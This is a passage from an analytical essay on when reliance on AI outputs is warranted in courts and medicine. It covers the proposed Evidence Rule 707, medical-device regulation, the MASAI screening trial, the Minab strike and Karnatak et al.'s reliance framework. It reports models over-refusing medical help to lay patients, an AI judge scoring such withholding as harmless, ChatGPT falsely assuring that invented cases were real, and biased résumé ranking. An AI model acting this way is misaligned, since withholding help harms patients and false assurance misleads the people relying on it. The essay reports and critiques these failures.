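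In its draft notes, the committee tells judges to ask whether the training data represent the population involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. These questions are mostly about the reference class.

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the draft notes advise judges to reject the evidence in most cases, unless an expert can show through validation studies that the process rarely goes wrong. The committee thus expects transparency by default but allows for computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable process can justify an output that nobody can trace.

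Durán and three co-authors defended that view for forensic evidence in *From understanding to justifying* (2024). Durán warns elsewhere that developers can artificially produce high accuracy by choosing the input data and tuning the settings, which is a strong reason for the draft's questions about independent testing. An opposing lawyer also needs enough access to the system to find out where it fails, which a reliability score doesn't provide.

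Supporters of Rule 707 include the American College of Trial Lawyers, which argues that AI outputs often work like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI outputs as evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

Opponents disagree among themselves about what is wrong with it:

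- **It could let in more bad evidence.** The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supports the aim but thinks the original text would encourage unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that courts can already admit AI evidence without an expert, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports.
- **It covers too much.** A group of trial lawyers feared that the original wording would catch location data and surveillance footage, which courts admit routinely, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.
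- **It costs too much.** Poorer litigants may not be able to pay for technical experts, and richer ones could use the rule to cause delay.
- **It is too early.** Some commenters saw no problem yet and wanted to wait.

Roth's reply seems right about current law, since a judge who admits an output through an ordinary witness may never ask how often the system is wrong. The objection about cost is harder to answer. A defendant facing face-recognition evidence benefits if the prosecution has to produce an expert, but a defendant who wants to use AI evidence has to pay for his own.

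On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule until it had consulted technology experts, and in June the judiciary's standing committee sent the rule back for further study. At a 15 October meeting, panellists struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, Overley wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

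Bellin proposes applying hearsay law to AI outputs. That law generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. The committee thought it probably wouldn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. But the inability to cross-examine is also a reason to exclude AI outputs, since courts exclude hearsay largely because the other side can't question whoever made the statement. This disagreement resembles the earlier one over whether a model's output counts as testimony or as an instrument reading.

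The committee is also keeping in reserve a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which are fake recordings or images made with AI. A party who calls a video fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Only then would the other side have to prove that the video is more likely than not genuine. This resembles Kumārila's approach, because it accepts the video by default and ignores bare suspicion. Rule 707 is closer to the demand for certification before a high-stakes action. Treating the two kinds of evidence differently is reasonable while few videos in court are fake. According to Baker Botts, only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had reported a deepfake challenge, though a good fake might go unchallenged.

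Ontario may act sooner. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes a proposal, now with the province's attorney general, that would make parties disclose the AI system they used, what prompts they gave it and how its developers trained it. Judges would then decide whether it was reliable. The Toronto Lawyers' Association questioned whether courts need new rules at all.

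### What regulators require in medicine

In the United States, some software that gives doctors recommendations doesn't need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 doesn't count it as a medical device. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. A program that suggests a dose might qualify if it shows the guideline it used, the patient's weight and kidney function, and the calculation.

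Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption. Its maker generally has to obtain FDA authorisation, often by showing that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. That seldom requires a randomised trial. A doctor may then rely on the system even if no one can follow how it analyses a scan.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment into risk classes. The highest class covers software whose errors could cause death or irreversible harm. The maker has to provide clinical evidence, which an independent body assesses in all but the lowest class. The AI Act adds duties for medical AI that needs such an assessment, but they don't apply to medical devices until August 2027 at the earliest. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. The maker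 must also help that person stay aware of automation bias.

Both systems depend on what the maker intends the software for. A doctor who types a patient's symptoms into a general-purpose chatbot may therefore be relying on software no medical regulator has assessed.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms were worth a second reading. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening with AI, which scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

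| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using the AI made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have harmed the patient, so the last two rows matter too. If the AI had caused radiologists to miss dangerous cancers, more cancers would probably have appeared before the next screening. Slightly fewer appeared, though the difference could be due to chance.

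This is good evidence for the whole process of the AI and radiologists working together. It is weaker evidence for the AI alone, since the trial can't separate the benefit of the marks from that of the scores. Other hospitals have different equipment and patients, so they would need to confirm the results locally. The trial also hasn't shown that fewer women die. But a hospital could use these figures in the cost rule, because they come from ordinary screening and not from old images that a developer chose.

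### When a cautious answer does harm

Medical checks can do harm by holding back good answers. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) discusses IatroBench, a test that collected 3,600 answers from six models on 60 clinical situations in which the usual routes to care had failed or weren't available. It measured harm both from dangerous advice and from withholding needed help. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed guidance on safely reducing a drug dose, while a patient with the same problem was told only to seek professional help.

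A physician rated some medical answers as harmful because of what they withheld, and a model used as a judge rated 73% of those answers as causing no such harm. Its ratings agreed with the physician's barely more often than chance. A developer who used this judge to approve medical answers could make a model less useful while its safety score improved. The cost rule is misleading in the same way if people count only the losses from wrong answers that get through.

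### The Minab school strike

In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. It is therefore too early to say how much the AI contributed. US forces struck at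 least one target every 86 seconds on average, so investigators would need to establish how many people reviewed the targets and what each reviewer could check.

### A tested process, a checkable basis or a responsible person

Courts and medical regulators combine three kinds of protection in different ways:

| Use | Tested process | Basis that someone can check | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
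| Citation in a court filing | Doesn't replace the lookup | Yes, the case itself | The lawyer who files it |
| AI evidence under the revised Rule 707 | Yes | Usually, through an expert | The party that offers it |
| US medical software outside device law | Not under that law | Yes | The clinician |
| AI medical device | Yes | Not always | The clinician and the maker |

How much checking a high-stakes decision needs depends largely on how much effort a check takes and how conclusive it is. A lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case exists, so even an excellent record doesn't justify skipping the check. A radiologist has no such test for a mammogram that appears clear, because a missed cancer may not become apparent for a year or more. The best available substitute is to test the whole process on many women. Forensic evidence is often hard to check for the same reason, since nobody can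 look up whether two blurred faces belong to the same person.

All four uses have a responsible person, but they also require more than that person's word. The New York lawyer was fully responsible for his brief and still filed 14 invented cases. Responsibility gives a person a reason to check, and victims can hold that person to account in a way they can't with a model. But the person can catch errors only with the time, skill and information to find them.

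Unlike the cost rule, Rule 707 doesn't vary with the stakes. In both a dispute over a dented car and a murder trial, a judge would ask whether the AI system was more likely than not reliable. A murder conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, but that protects the defendant only if jurors can judge how much weight to give the output. The committee's notes suggest warning jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong. A warning alone seems a weak safeguard, because people readily accept fluent explanations from models.

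### The framework for warranted reliance

Karnatak and colleagues ask when a particular user has adequate grounds for relying on a particular output. Many tests of human reliance look at whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A doctor could do well on such a test because the system happened to be right whenever she accepted its answer without thinking. Karnatak and colleagues want to know whether she had good reason to accept it. Assuming that the system is accurate enough to begin with, they set three conditions:

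- **Epistemic humility.** The system shows where its competence ends and what the user should do about it, and it keeps doing so when she asks follow-up questions.
- **Epistemic access.** She can see which evidence supports each claim and why the system selected it, and she can challenge or correct the output.
- **Resistance to epistemic injustice.** The system doesn't give people's knowledge less weight because of who they are, and it takes seriously the needs of users without professional status.

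They consider all three necessary, so a high score on one can't make up for failing another. A hiring tool could explain its rankings clearly and state its limits but still rank people by their names. They cite an audit that tested three models on 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions, changing only the names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the racial comparisons.

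The framework is most useful for finding failures that an accuracy score doesn't measure. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT gave false assurance that cases it had invented were real. Better-calibrated first answers wouldn't have prevented this, so developers need to test what happens when users question an output. Legal research tools that cite real cases can fail in another way. A lawyer may be able to open every linked case but still need an hour to discover that one doesn't support the claim. Under the framework, the link gives her access only if she has time at work to check that.

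Karnatak and colleagues also show that users can interpret a refusal to answer differently depending on how often the system refuses. AVA-AI, a research system that more than 2,200 professionals have used, at first had only about 50 reports to draw on and declined to answer 40% to 70% of the time. Users took this as a sign that the system wasn't very capable. After its collection grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users could take a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing.

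The claim that all three conditions are always necessary is harder to accept. If a model's output includes the factors of 2^67 − 1 and a statement that the model is never wrong, it fails the humility condition. But a reader who multiplies the factors still has excellent grounds for believing that the number isn't prime. Karnatak and colleagues could answer that claims of infallibility discourage people from checking. That is true, but it doesn't weaken the grounds of someone who has checked.

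The Swedish trial raises a similar doubt about access. A radiologist can examine a mammogram herself, but she can't see why the AI scored it 7 rather than 10, and a mammogram scored 7 doesn't get a second reading. The trial still gives the hospital a good reason to rely on the scores. Karnatak and colleagues allow alternatives, such as audits, when a company can't disclose how a system works. If a randomised trial counts as one of these, the access requirement is much easier to meet than their definition suggests.

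The third condition combines two problems. A ranking that changes with an applicant's name is poor evidence of her ability, so a recruiter has less warrant for believing it. Refusing to give a patient guidance that a psychiatrist would get is unfair and may be dangerous, but the patient's belief that she should see a doctor could still be well founded. A test of warrant alone wouldn't detect that she was denied help.

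Karnatak and colleagues say their framework sets out principles and isn't a scoring system. They expect the required level of each condition to depend on the context but give no method for setting it. A hospital could use the three conditions to decide what to examine, such as whether a system keeps its warnings when a doctor disagrees. It would still need to know the error rates and the likely harm to patients to decide how many outputs a second doctor should review.
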